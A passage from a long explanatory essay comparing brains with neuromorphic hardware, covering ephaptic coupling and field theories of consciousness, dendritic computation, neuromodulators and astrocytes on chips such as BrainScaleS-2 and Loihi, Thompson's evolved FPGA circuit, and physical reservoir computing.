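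A field spreads through fluid almost instantly, so the wave must be slow because the cells need time to charge and fire before they can activate others. At 0.1 metres per second, a wave covers 400 micrometres in 4 milliseconds.

*A historical review of ephaptic field research* calls this work unambiguous proof of ephaptic transmission. The work is strong evidence that a field can carry a wave through a slice, but weaker evidence about a normal brain, because one way Durand's group blocked synapses was to remove calcium, which also makes neurons easier to excite.

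Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) found a gentler effect in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*. They cut slices of visual cortex in two, left the halves touching, and triggered slow waves on one side at different rates. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm on the other side also sped up or slowed down, after an average of about 17 seconds. When they turned one half upside down, the influence disappeared, as it should if parallel cells are responding to a field. They tested this in only three slices, but the effect of a chemical leaking across the cut would be unlikely to depend on the tissue's orientation.

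### Are the fields strong enough in a living brain?

The evidence from living brains is less direct, because nobody can switch off a brain's electric field and leave its synapses working. In *Epileptic Activity Propagation by Electric Field Coupling*, Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2021) induced epileptic activity in four anaesthetised rats and cut through the hippocampus. About 54 per cent of the brief epileptic discharges crossed the cut, and inserting an insulating layer in the gap blocked them. Epileptic discharges involve unusually many neurons firing together, but theta waves, a normal rhythm, also crossed.

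Researchers can also apply a field from outside. *Induced neural phase precession through exogenous electric fields* describes an experiment in which electrodes on an awake monkey's scalp produced fields of up to 0.84 millivolts per millimetre. More than half of 81 neurons shifted the timing of their spikes to match the field, without firing more often. But in *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing*, Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2022) found that when a monkey's neurons were already following a brain rhythm closely, an applied field often made them follow it less closely. The effects of applied fields are therefore a poor guide to those of natural ones.

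The standard reason for doubt is that the fluid between neurons conducts well, which keeps voltage differences small. Shifman and Lewis (2018), in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics*, explain that modellers therefore usually simulate the neurons first and calculate the field afterwards, so the field can't influence the neurons in their models. There is also experimental evidence for the doubt. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* reports that Vöröslakos and colleagues needed about 1 volt per metre (1 millivolt per millimetre) to change firing rates in rats. Most of the other experiments found changes in the timing of spikes and not in their number, so this result conflicts with them less than it seems to.

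Anatomy can make a weak field more effective. In the cerebellum, the endings of basket cells form a cap around the start of a Purkinje cell's axon and confine the current there. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* describes how this confinement lets an extracellular voltage of only about 200 microvolts alter the Purkinje cell's firing.

*In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation* (Pinotsis and Miller, 2023) makes a much larger claim, that electric fields guide the neurons that hold a memory. Pinotsis and Miller reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember one of six positions for three quarters of a second. A model with ephaptic coupling fitted the data better than one without it for four positions in one brain area, but for only two in another. They also found that the field helped to predict neural activity at neighbouring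 locations far better than the activity helped to predict the field.

Pinotsis and Miller calculated the electric field from a model of the neural activity rather than measuring it separately. Each point in the calculated field combines activity from the surrounding tissue, so the field would contain information about neighbouring neurons even if it had no effect on them. Their later paper, *Ephaptic coupling can explain variability in neural activity* (2026), again uses a model of the field, and attributes some of the variation in brain rhythms between repetitions of a task to changes in the field's influence.

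There is good evidence that electric fields of natural strength can shift spike timing, but the evidence that they contribute much to normal thought is still weak.

### Consciousness as a field

Some theorists go beyond ephaptic coupling and identify consciousness with the field. The best-known version is by the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, who starts from the unity of experience. The neurons that respond to a ball's colour, shape and movement are in different places, and McFadden thinks that signals passing between them never bring this information together. But their fields overlap and form a single field. He holds that consciousness is the part of this field that can influence our actions, which it does through ephaptic coupling.

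One difficulty is that fields can overlap without unifying the information they carry. The field at any one point is a sum that many different combinations of activity could produce. Recovering the ball's colour and shape would require looking at the field in many places, so the information would still be spread out in space, as it was in the neurons.

Another problem for field theories of consciousness is that much of the best evidence for ephaptic coupling concerns slow oscillations, which are strongest in deep sleep, when people usually report little or no experience. A field theorist has to say that the field's pattern matters more than its strength or its influence on neurons, and specify which patterns are conscious.

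Critics also ask why strong outside fields don't disrupt consciousness. A hospital scanner's magnetic field of 3 teslas is tens of trillions of times stronger than the brain's own magnetic field at the scalp, yet people in scanners think normally. McFadden has a good reply to this example. A steady magnetic field doesn't push on stationary charges, and ions in the brain move slowly. Moving the head through the field does induce an electric field, but a change of 1 tesla per second produces only about 0.04 millivolts per millimetre, around a twentieth of the weakest field that shifted spikes in the rat slices. Outside electric fields barely penetrate the head, because charges on its surface rearrange and cancel most of the field inside.

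The objection is harder to answer for electrodes on the scalp, which avoid this screening. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* cites an estimate that people need 4 to 6 milliamperes for a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre. The usual limit of 2 milliamperes would then produce 0.3 to 0.5 millivolts per millimetre, close to the natural strength of gamma rhythms. People who receive such currents typically notice tingling skin or flickering light, but no large overall change in their experience. If experience is the field, changing the field should change experience directly, whatever the neurons do. McFadden could answer that a smooth applied field leaves the fine detail of the natural one intact, but he would again need to explain which features of the field matter for experience.

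This objection is weaker against Godfrey-Smith's view. The rhythms he has in mind consist of ions moving back and forth across membranes, and an added field of this strength barely changes that movement. His view requires rhythms and spikes to influence one another, but not that experience be located in the space between cells.

Supporters of field theories sometimes overstate their evidence. Scientific American's *Consciousness Might Hide in Our Brain’s Electric Fields* cites retinal neurons that pass on signals without spiking. But most of these cells release transmitter at ordinary synapses, so the lack of spikes doesn't show that they communicate through electric fields.

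The engineer Colin Hales argues for chips that physically generate fields organised like the brain's, because a computer that calculates the brain's field does not produce one. This would test realisation in the strictest sense, since a chip could fail the test even if its spikes matched a brain's perfectly.

### Why a chip's fields stay out of the computation

Chips also contain electric fields. Two wires 40 nanometres apart with 0.8 volts between them produce a field of 20,000 volts per millimetre, about 20 million times stronger than a typical field in the brain. But the field is confined to the gap between the wires, and engineers work hard to stop it from affecting anything else.

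They call the unwanted influence of one wire on another crosstalk. Neighbouring wires act as the two plates of a capacitor, so when the voltage on one jumps by V, the voltage on an undriven neighbour shifts by

ΔV = V × C_c / (C_c + C_g)

where C_c is the capacitance between the wires and C_g is the neighbour's capacitance to everything else. If C_c is a tenth of the total, a jump of 0.8 volts shifts the neighbour by 0.08 volts. A logic gate that switches at about 0.4 volts ignores this and passes on a clean 0 or 1. Crosstalk can still delay a signal, so designers space the wires out, put grounded wires between them, and check that every signal will arrive on time.

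Analog neurons are more vulnerable to crosstalk because their transistors, when operated below threshold, magnify small disturbances just as they magnify mismatch. Designers therefore shield the sensitive parts. Crosstalk is physically quite similar to ephaptic coupling, but human designers treat it as a flaw and almost always remove it. Circuits produced by artificial evolution have occasionally exploited stray coupling.

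### Rhythms that travel by wire

Spiking chips can nevertheless produce rhythms. For example, one group of model neurons can excite a second group that inhibits the first. The first group fires, the second responds and silences it, the inhibition fades, and the first group fires again. If this cycle takes 25 milliseconds, the network has a 40-hertz rhythm. Brains produce some of their rhythms in much the same way, but model neurons on a chip influence each other only through connections that the designer or user has specified.

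This makes it possible to test Godfrey-Smith's statement of March 2026 that, as far as he knew, building rhythms into a machine would take "a different kind of hardware from anything around". The statement is false if it means only that no machine has large-scale electrical rhythms, because every processor with a clock has a rhythm that spans much of the chip and determines when things happen in it. The clock is not much like a brain rhythm, though, because the computation does not affect the clock's timing.

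The analog chip BrainScaleS-2 is a better counterexample. When a network on it oscillates, the voltages on hundreds of capacitors rise and fall together, and the spikes both cause these voltage changes and depend on them. Loihi stores membrane potentials as numbers, so the physical oscillation is in the traffic of spike packets and the power the chip draws.

Godfrey-Smith says that brain rhythms are more than the combined effect of signals between cells, but the rhythms on BrainScaleS-2 are only that. Moving two of its neurons further apart makes no difference to the rhythm if the connections and delays stay the same. He wants hardware in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect the rhythms, and he is right that today's spiking chips don't meet that standard. How much this counts against them depends on the experiments in tissue. If these show that electric fields contribute little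 to the brain's rhythms, then the rhythms that analog neurons produce through their connections are a closer copy than he allows.

### Oscillator chips and shared media

Some chips compute with rhythms directly. In 2022 researchers at the University of Minnesota presented one with 1,968 ring oscillators, each a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping. A standard simplified equation for such networks is

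dθ_i/dt = ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the position of oscillator i in its cycle, ω_i is its natural speed, and K_ij is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive K pulls two oscillators into step, and a negative K pushes them into opposite phases. An engineer can use this to divide a group of people into two teams with as many pairs of rivals as possible split between them. Each person is represented by an oscillator, and each pair of rivals gets a negative K. The oscillators settle into two sets with opposite phases, which correspond to the two teams, though this division is not always the best possible one.

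These chips compute with physical oscillations. But the oscillators influence each other through wires and don't send spikes, and the user wants their phases to settle so that a digital circuit can read the answer.

Magnetic oscillators come closer to what Godfrey-Smith describes. In 2020 a group led from the University of Gothenburg synchronised up to 64 of them in a thin film. In each oscillator, a current through a narrow constriction makes the magnetisation rotate billions of times a second. Neighbouring oscillators interact through the film, without a wire for each pair, so the size and spacing of the constrictions affect whether they synchronise. The devices' rhythm depends on their geometry, but they have no equivalent of a neuron's spikes or membrane.

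In 2017 Paschalis Gkoupidenis and colleagues immersed an array of conducting-polymer transistors in a single electrolyte, a fluid containing ions. A voltage applied to the fluid affected all the transistors at once, and the fluid also linked individual transistors. This is an unusually direct counterpart to neurons in a shared medium, and its signals also involve moving ions. However, the large-scale rhythm came from outside the array, whereas a brain's neurons generate their own. Milinkovic includes "fluidic" and "field-based" systems among the hardware that might suit a conscious machine, but leaves open whether anyone could make one that works.

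Engineers could also build ephaptic coupling into an analog spiking chip. In the usual design, one side of each neuron's capacitor connects to a fixed voltage. Connecting it instead to a mesh of resistors, like the one in Mead and Mahowald's silicon retina, would make the neurons' currents flow through a shared medium. The "outside" voltage at neuron i would then be

V_e,i = Σ_j R_ij I_j

where I_j is the current that neuron j sends into the mesh and R_ij is larger for neurons that are close together. The circuit would compare the inside voltage minus V_e,i with the threshold. To match the rat experiments, the mesh should shift a neuron by up to about 2 per cent of the distance from rest to threshold. Neurogrid already has a mesh that spreads synaptic input among neighbouring neurons, but it imitates overlapping branches and not the voltage outside the cells.

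Such a chip would have spikes, continuous voltages and a shared medium that each neuron changed and responded to, and its layout would affect its rhythms. It would meet most of Godfrey-Smith's requirements for the hardware, though its charges would be electrons in a flat grid rather than ions in three-dimensional tissue.

A digital chip could produce nearly the same spikes by calculating the sum over R_ij at every step. A computational functionalist would then see the mesh as just an efficient way to do many additions at once. McFadden and Hales would see an important difference between the two chips, because only the chip with the mesh would have a field that its neurons shared. Even that chip might not satisfy them, since its voltages would be confined to a network of resistors and the field around it could be nothing like a brain's.

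## Dendrites, neuromodulators and glia

The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as a single point with one voltage. A real neuron has branching dendrites, sits in fluid full of chemicals that alter how it responds, and depends on other cells called glia. Engineers have put working versions of all three on neuromorphic chips, though people who compare brains with machines often say the chips have none of them. These versions usually reproduce some effect of the biological part but leave out the chemistry that produces it.

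Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) write in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* that biological neurons are more complex than artificial ones, partly because they have dendrites with separate sets of inputs and are modulated by acetylcholine and dopamine. They recommend starting from such features when trying to build a conscious machine, but don't claim that one would need them.

### Spikes and sequences in dendrites

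Neuroscientists once regarded dendrites as passive cables, in which a signal fades on its way to the cell body. Large pyramidal cells in layer 5, the main output cells of the cortex, extend a long "apical" dendrite up to layer 1, at the surface. Layer 1 has the highest density of excitatory synapses in the cortex (Suzuki and Aru, 2025, *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*). This wiring was puzzling because, if dendrites were passive, most of these synapses would hardly affect the cell.

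Dendrites produce spikes of their own. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, channels that open only when the transmitter glutamate binds to them and the local voltage is already raised. At rest, a magnesium ion plugs the channel. When enough neighbouring synapses are active together, the voltage rises, magnesium leaves some channels, and the current through them raises the voltage further. This produces an NMDA spike, a plateau of raised voltage in one branch. The spike usually requires about 10 to 50 closely grouped inputs and lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (Schemmel, Kriener and colleagues, 2017).

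One NMDA spike rarely makes the cell fire, but several on different branches can trigger a larger calcium spike where the apical dendrite divides. This calcium spike makes the cell body fire a burst. The cell therefore combines its inputs in stages, and the same number of inputs can have a large effect or almost none, depending on where they arrive.

A neuron's response also depends on the order of its inputs. Suppose signals from three synapses take 2, 4 and 6 milliseconds to reach the cell body. If the farthest synapse is active first and the others follow at intervals of 2 milliseconds, all three signals arrive together at 6 milliseconds. In the reverse order they arrive at 2, 6 and 10 milliseconds, so the peak voltage is lower. Wilfrid Rall predicted this effect in the 1960s. In 2010 Tiago Branco, Beverley Clark and Michael Häusser confirmed it in slices of cortex by releasing glutamate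 at successive points along a single dendrite. Sequences that moved towards the cell body produced larger responses, and NMDA receptors increased the difference.

### Anaesthesia and the upper dendrites

In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum reported an experiment that connects these dendrites with consciousness. They made layer 5 cells in mice sensitive to light and used an optical probe to stimulate only the upper ends of the apical dendrites. Most inputs there come from higher areas of the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, so the light imitated feedback from those regions.

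In awake mice, the stimulation quickly made the cells fire. Under anaesthesia with isoflurane, urethane, or ketamine plus xylazine, the signal faded on its way down the dendrite and produced few spikes or none. According to the Einstein Center for Neurosciences Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, blocking certain metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine had the same effect, as did inactivating the higher-order thalamus. Metabotropic receptors start chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly.

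Suzuki, Larkum, Jaan Aru and others built Dendritic Integration Theory on such findings. They think that activity can circulate between the cortex and the thalamus only while the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells are coupled to their cell bodies. Decoupling the two breaks these loops and ends the complex brain-wide activity that they associate with consciousness, so the metabotropic receptors act as a switch for that activity. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (Phillips, Bachmann and Storm, 2018) had already proposed that general anaesthetics might affect mental states through the apical dendrites.

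Other experiments support the association. Suzuki and Aru describe one in which activity in the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells became decoupled from activity in the cell bodies as animals lost consciousness, then recoupled as they recovered. A similar decoupling occurs during sleep spindles, which are short bursts of rhythmic activity in non-REM sleep that the dendrites follow but the cell bodies don't.

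None of this shows that decoupling causes unconsciousness, because anaesthetics have many other effects. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describes experiments in which propofol made relay cells in the mouse thalamus less likely to fire, so some anaesthetics also weaken incoming sensory signals. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* traces another anaesthetic's effect on layer 5 cells to a potassium channel.

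Ketamine in particular raises the possibility that the decoupling goes with being unresponsive rather than with having no experience. In the EEG study by Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues, unresponsive people given ketamine later reported dream-like experiences. Suzuki and Larkum gave mice ketamine combined with xylazine, a sedative, and mice can't report dreams.

The theory also faces evidence that much of the cortex is dispensable. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that cats and rats without a cortex behave almost normally, and that epilepsy patients remain conscious after surgeons remove large parts of their cortex. They reply that at least some types of consciousness probably involve the cortex. Flies and octopuses have no layer 5 cells, so if they have experiences, something else must produce them.

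If the theory is right, a chemical change within single cells can switch the activity of the whole brain. That would be a clear example of the integration across scales that Milinkovic and Aru look for.

### Dendrites on chips

On BrainScaleS-2, as Müller and colleagues explain, users can join several neuron circuits into one neuron with several compartments. Each compartment has its own voltage, and an adjustable conductance g_c carries a current between any two that are connected:

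I = g_c (V_1 − V_2)

Schemmel, Kriener and colleagues designed a circuit that lets each compartment generate its own spikes. It continuously compares the compartment's voltage with a threshold. Below the threshold, the voltage leaks towards rest. Above it, the circuit switches to a stronger conductance that pulls the voltage up to a plateau, and a digital counter ends the plateau after a set time. With other settings, the same circuit produces a calcium spike or an ordinary sodium spike. Aamir, Müller and colleagues built the neuron on a prototype chip with 32 neuron circuits and measured its behaviour (*A Mixed-Signal Structured AdEx Neuron for Accelerated Neuromorphic Cores*, 2018).

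This design can also imitate decoupling. Suppose a plateau holds the dendrite 40 millivolts above rest and the cell body fires at 15. The cell body's voltage settles where the current from the dendrite equals its own leak, which is at

40 × g_c / (g_c + g_leak)

millivolts above rest. If the two conductances are equal, this is 20 millivolts and the neuron fires. If g_c is a quarter of g_leak, it is only 8 and the neuron stays silent, although inputs to the cell body can still make it fire. Reducing one setting therefore blocks feedback much as anaesthesia did in the mice. In a mouse, however, the coupling depends on receptors, reactions inside the cell and signals from the thalamus, while on the chip a user chooses it.

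Schemmel, Kriener and colleagues list other simplifications. The circuit responds to voltage alone, while a real NMDA receptor needs both a raised voltage and glutamate, and the glutamate concentration affects how long a real plateau lasts. Each compartment also takes up a neuron circuit, so a chip with 512 circuits can hold only 128 neurons if each has four compartments.

Another approach is to copy the delays in dendrites. A capacitor takes time to charge through a large resistance, and 1 gigaohm with 1 picofarad gives a time constant of 1 millisecond. *Dendritic Computation through Exploiting Resistive Memory as both Delays and Weights* (Payvand and Demirag, 2023) uses resistive memory cells for this. The resistance of these cells varies a lot in their high-resistance state, which is a problem in a crossbar but here provides a useful range of delays. The delays make inputs that arrive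 in the right sequence line up, as they do on a dendrite. In a simulated test of detecting abnormal heartbeats, the design needed up to 100 times less power and memory than comparable recurrent spiking networks without delays.

*DenRAM* (2023) describes the first spiking network to combine analog dendritic circuits of this sort with resistive memory. In simulations of two tasks that depend on timing, the network was more accurate than recurrent networks with the same number of parameters.

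Kwabena Boahen, who designed silicon ion channels with Hynna, wants to base computing on the order in which inputs arrive. In 2022 he proposed a transistor with a row of gates over a ferroelectric material, which stays polarised after a voltage pulse. Pulses on the gates switch the material section by section, and the transistor conducts fully only if the pulses arrive in order from one end of the row. Five inputs can arrive in 120 orders, so one such device can detect a very specific event. Boahen aims to save energy by sending far fewer signals. His original design was a concept, but a team that included him reported in 2023 that a device with several gates could distinguish some pulse sequences.

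These designs show that a chip can perform dendritic computation in its physical circuits, not only in software. They do less to meet Milinkovic and Aru's demand for scale integration. Each compartment on BrainScaleS-2 is another circuit of the same size as the rest, so adding compartments makes the neuron more complicated but doesn't make it depend on molecular events inside each compartment.

### Neuromodulators and the third factor

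Neuromodulators are chemicals such as dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Small groups of cells deep in the brain release them through axons that branch over large areas, and the chemicals can spread well beyond the synapse. They mostly change how neurons respond to other inputs, often for seconds or longer. For example, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators, although its wiring stays the same.

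Neuromodulators are linked to consciousness because their levels change with sleep and waking. Acetylcholine is plentiful in the cortex during wakefulness and REM sleep and scarce in deep sleep. Suzuki and Aru cite an experiment in which activating acetylcholine receptors in the prefrontal cortex made animals recover from anaesthesia sooner. In their theory, acetylcholine helps keep the dendrites coupled. But we would also expect these findings if neuromodulators only kept the cortex in a state that makes experience possible, without being part of what experience consists of.

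Chip designers have mainly copied the role of neuromodulators in learning. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity uses two factors, the spikes of the sending neuron and those of the receiving one. These don't tell the synapse whether the outcome was good, and a reward may come a second or more after the spikes that earned it. Three-factor learning rules deal with this by giving each synapse a fading record of recent spike pairings, called an eligibility trace, e:

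de/dt = −e/τ_e + S

dw/dt = η M e

S is the contribution of each new pairing, w is the synapse's weight, and η sets the speed of learning. M, the third factor, represents a neuromodulator and has the same value at many synapses. If τ_e is 1 second, a pairing half a second before the reward keeps 61 per cent of its effect, and one 3 seconds before keeps 5 per cent. When M is zero, the weights don't change. M is negative when the outcome was worse than expected, and the eligible synapses then weaken.

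Biological evidence supports the rule. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged synapses in the mouse striatum only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after glutamate had activated them.

On Loihi, reward spikes carry a positive or negative number to a chosen group of synapses. Loihi 2 can also send different third factors to particular synapses. On BrainScaleS-2, each synapse has an analog sensor that measures how closely the spikes of the two neurons it connects follow each other. A processor on the chip reads the sensors, applies the reward and updates the weights. In 2019 the Heidelberg group trained a prototype to play a simplified version of Pong. The processor also simulated the game, and the third factor was the reward for aiming the paddle well minus the recent average reward.

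Such learning rules can also include the chemistry inside a synapse, but only as variables. Atoui and colleagues implemented a rule for lasting memories in which strong stimulation marks a synapse and causes the neuron to make proteins, which the marked synapse captures. The chip's processor runs all of the rule except the analog calcium signal that starts the process. It stores the amount of protein as a whole number that rises when the synapse has changed enough and otherwise decays.

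DYNAP-SE2 has something closer to a neuromodulator's effect on excitability, though its designers introduced it for convenience. Changing one of a core's shared settings makes all 256 of its neurons more or less responsive at once. In a brain, by contrast, two neighbouring cells may respond to the same dopamine in opposite ways because they have different receptors, and the brain's own activity determines when it releases the dopamine.

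### Nitric oxide and the limits of a broadcast

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) uses nitric oxide to show how much a neuron does besides sending spikes. Nitric oxide is a gas that acts as a messenger in the brain. It passes through cell membranes, so it can affect any suitable cell it reaches, even one with no synaptic connection to the source. Cao also cites work on nitric oxide that travels from blood vessels to axons, so the source need not be a neuron. Seth explains that an artificial neuron would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. He adds that dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas.

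A single broadcast number leaves out where the gas goes. If a small source steadily releases Q molecules a second, the concentration at distance r is

C(r) = Q / (4π D r) × e^(−r/λ)

where D measures how fast the gas diffuses. The length λ is the square root of D times the average time a molecule lasts before it reacts with something. If λ is 50 micrometres, a cell 10 micrometres away receives about 60 times the concentration that reaches a cell 100 micrometres away. With many sources switching on and off, each point in the tissue has its own changing level. In the three-factor rule, by contrast, every synapse in the group receives the same M.

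Engineers could reproduce this gradient. In a mesh of resistors like the silicon retina's, with a leak to ground at each point, voltage spreads and fades with distance much as the gas does. A digital chip could instead calculate the concentration at points on a grid. With points 10 micrometres apart, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would need about 1.2 trillion, or roughly one for every 800 synapses. If differences over a single micrometre matter, the number rises a thousandfold, to about one per synapse. That would be an enormous calculation, but not obviously harder than simulating the synapses.

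Cao's example is therefore a stronger argument against replacing neurons one at a time in a living brain than against building a whole artificial brain. A replacement neuron among living cells would have to detect and release nitric oxide gas throughout its volume. A machine with no living cells would only need to reproduce the gas's effects. But it has many effects, including changes to ion channels, synapses and blood flow, and each would need its own circuit or program. Cao uses such entangled functions to argue more broadly against silicon minds.

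Hardware can use real chemistry, and a few devices do. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes how, in 2020, Keene and colleagues connected an organic electronic device directly to cells that release dopamine. The dopamine changed how well the device conducted, so it worked as an artificial synapse. The article also mentions an experimental dendrite that works with ions. Both are single devices, far from a network.

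### Astrocytes

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the human brain has roughly as many of them as neurons. Astrocytes are star-shaped glia whose fine branches wrap around synapses and blood vessels. They remove glutamate and potassium that neurons release, help supply neurons with fuel, and influence local blood flow. They don't fire spikes, but their internal calcium level rises and falls over seconds in response to nearby activity.

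Astrocytes also seem to affect signalling. Cao's notes cite experiments on hippocampal slices in which glutamate from glia synchronised neurons. They also cite work on fruit flies in which astrocytes directly controlled startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. Astrocytes can signal with ATP too, which the brain also uses for energy.

The case for linking astrocytes to consciousness is mostly circumstantial. In 2012 Alexander Thrane and colleagues found that anaesthetics suppressed calcium signals in mouse astrocytes, even at doses too low to change how neurons responded to a touch on the whiskers. They used isoflurane, urethane, and ketamine with xylazine, the same drugs that Suzuki and Larkum later used. These drugs disrupt both astrocytes and dendrites, so it is hard to identify the basis of consciousness from what anaesthesia changes. Mice that lack the receptor behind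 most of the larger astrocyte calcium signals also behave largely normally, which is evidence against a central role for these signals.

In 2019, Guangzhi Tang, Ioannis Polykretis, Konstantinos Michmizos and colleagues at Rutgers University put a model astrocyte on Loihi, built from the same compartments that the chip uses for neurons. The model slowly accumulates spikes from many synapses to represent the build-up of a chemical messenger inside the cell. When the total is high enough, the astrocyte sends a burst of input to a group of neurons, which then fire together. The researchers also used it to switch spike-timing-dependent plasticity on and off. In 2020, Polykretis, Tang and Michmizos used a network of neurons and astrocytes on Loihi to make a six-legged robot walk with two gaits.

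The astrocyte and the neurons use the same circuits, so they differ only in their settings and connections. The astrocyte is slow because its leak factor is close to 1. If the chip stores this factor in steps of 1/4,096 and updates every millisecond, the slowest possible leak has a time constant of about 4.1 seconds, which is just about slow enough.

Other engineers have used model astrocytes to make hardware tolerate faults. In a 2018 design by Junxiu Liu, Jim Harkin and colleagues, when a neuron loses some of its synapses, a model astrocyte strengthens the rest, so the neuron fires at nearly its old rate. They called this self-repair, but it restores the network's function without rebuilding the broken parts. An autopoietic system would have to rebuild its own material.

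The chips don't reproduce the work glia do to keep neurons alive. Cao notes that neurons can't survive without glia, inside or outside the brain. Deleting the astrocytes from Loihi would change how the robot walks, but every neuron circuit would still have power. This omission matters most to people who, like Seth, tie consciousness to life.

| Feature | Biological mechanism | Best hardware version | What is missing |
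|---|---|---|---|
| Local dendritic spikes | NMDA and calcium channels open and drive the voltage up | Plateau circuits in BrainScaleS-2 compartments | Glutamate, magnesium and calcium |
| Sensitivity to input order | Delays along the branch, with NMDA receptors increasing the effect | Resistive-memory delays in DenRAM; Boahen's ferroelectric transistor | The receptors that strengthen the response |
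| Coupling of upper dendrites to the cell body | Metabotropic receptors and input from the thalamus | Adjustable conductance between BrainScaleS-2 compartments | Control by the network's own chemistry |
| Neuromodulators in learning | Dopamine changes recently active synapses | Reward signals on Loihi, Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 | Release, diffusion and receptors |
| Neuromodulators and excitability | Receptors alter how each cell responds | Settings shared by a DYNAP-SE2 core | Different effects on different cells |
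| Nitric oxide | A gas that diffuses through membranes | No large-scale version; a resistive mesh could copy its spread | Its many effects on cells and blood vessels |
| Astrocytes' influence on synapses | Slow calcium signals and released chemicals | Astrocyte model on Loihi | The calcium and the chemicals |
| Astrocytes' support for neurons | Fuel supply and removal of glutamate and potassium | None; a power supply runs every circuit | Neurons' dependence on other cells to stay alive |

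## Circuits and materials that compute with their own physics

Engineers normally decide what each part of a chip should do and suppress everything else it does. Another approach is to find a use for the way a chip or a piece of material already behaves, including the effects of its stray couplings and irregularities. The device's abilities then depend on physical details that no program or wiring diagram contains. Some biological naturalists think the same is true of brains.

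### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit he produced by artificial evolution at the University of Sussex. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits that a user writes into its memory. The circuit occupied a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, configured by 1,800 bits. It had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

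Many people thought this task was impossible. It would be easy with a clock to time the input, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. It then scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from mixing and mutating existing strings, and the higher a string scored, the more likely it was to be used. At about five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

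The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts, and after 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem absurd to a digital designer. The last stray errors disappeared around generation 4,100. Although the cells were logic gates, the scoring did not require their transistors to settle at 0 or 1 inside the circuit, and Thompson concluded that the circuit worked as a continuous analog system.

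To find which cells the circuit needed, he then held randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and released any whose loss made the circuit worse. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path to the output. One sent its output to no other cell, yet the circuit worked very badly when Thompson held that cell constant. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

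The circuit's only measure of time was how fast its own components responded, and this varies with temperature. It worked perfectly across the roughly 10-degree Celsius range in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows, wrong pulses appeared in the output.

He also suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same type, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He did not test this in the paper, but he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7 per cent, so it depended to a modest degree on its particular piece of silicon. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly in the new place, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

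A simulation of the circuit diagram with ideal logic gates would wrongly predict that the unconnected cells made no difference. The circuit therefore lacks what Milinkovic calls algorithmic closure, at least at the level of its diagram. A simulation that included the power wiring and stray couplings might still reproduce the behaviour. Thompson notes that designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. The experiment shows that a diagram can be the wrong level of description, which is a warning to anyone who hopes to reproduce a brain from a list of its connections.

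### Training only the readout

Thompson's method changes the circuit until it does something useful. Physical reservoir computing leaves the material alone and trains only the way its state is read. The scheme has two equations:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

y = W x

Here u is the input, usually a voltage, and x is the state of the material, which engineers measure through signals such as the voltages at many electrodes. The function f describes how the material responds, and engineers don't need to know it in detail. The output y is a weighted sum of the measurements, with the weights in W. To train the system, an engineer feeds in known inputs, records x, and calculates the weights that bring y closest to the desired output.

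A material needs three properties to work as a reservoir. The first is fading memory, which means that recent inputs affect its state and much older ones don't. The second is a nonlinear response, because the readout can only take a weighted sum of the material's state. The third is separation, which means that inputs requiring different outputs leave the material in different states.

Suppose a material receives either a pulse or no pulse at each step, and the system has to report whether the last two inputs differed. Each pulse adds 1 to a stored charge s, and half of the charge leaks away between steps. One electrode measures s and another measures a response equal to s². If the material has no charge before the two inputs, the weighted sum 3s − 2s² is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

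| First input | Second input | s | s² | Output, 3s − 2s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |

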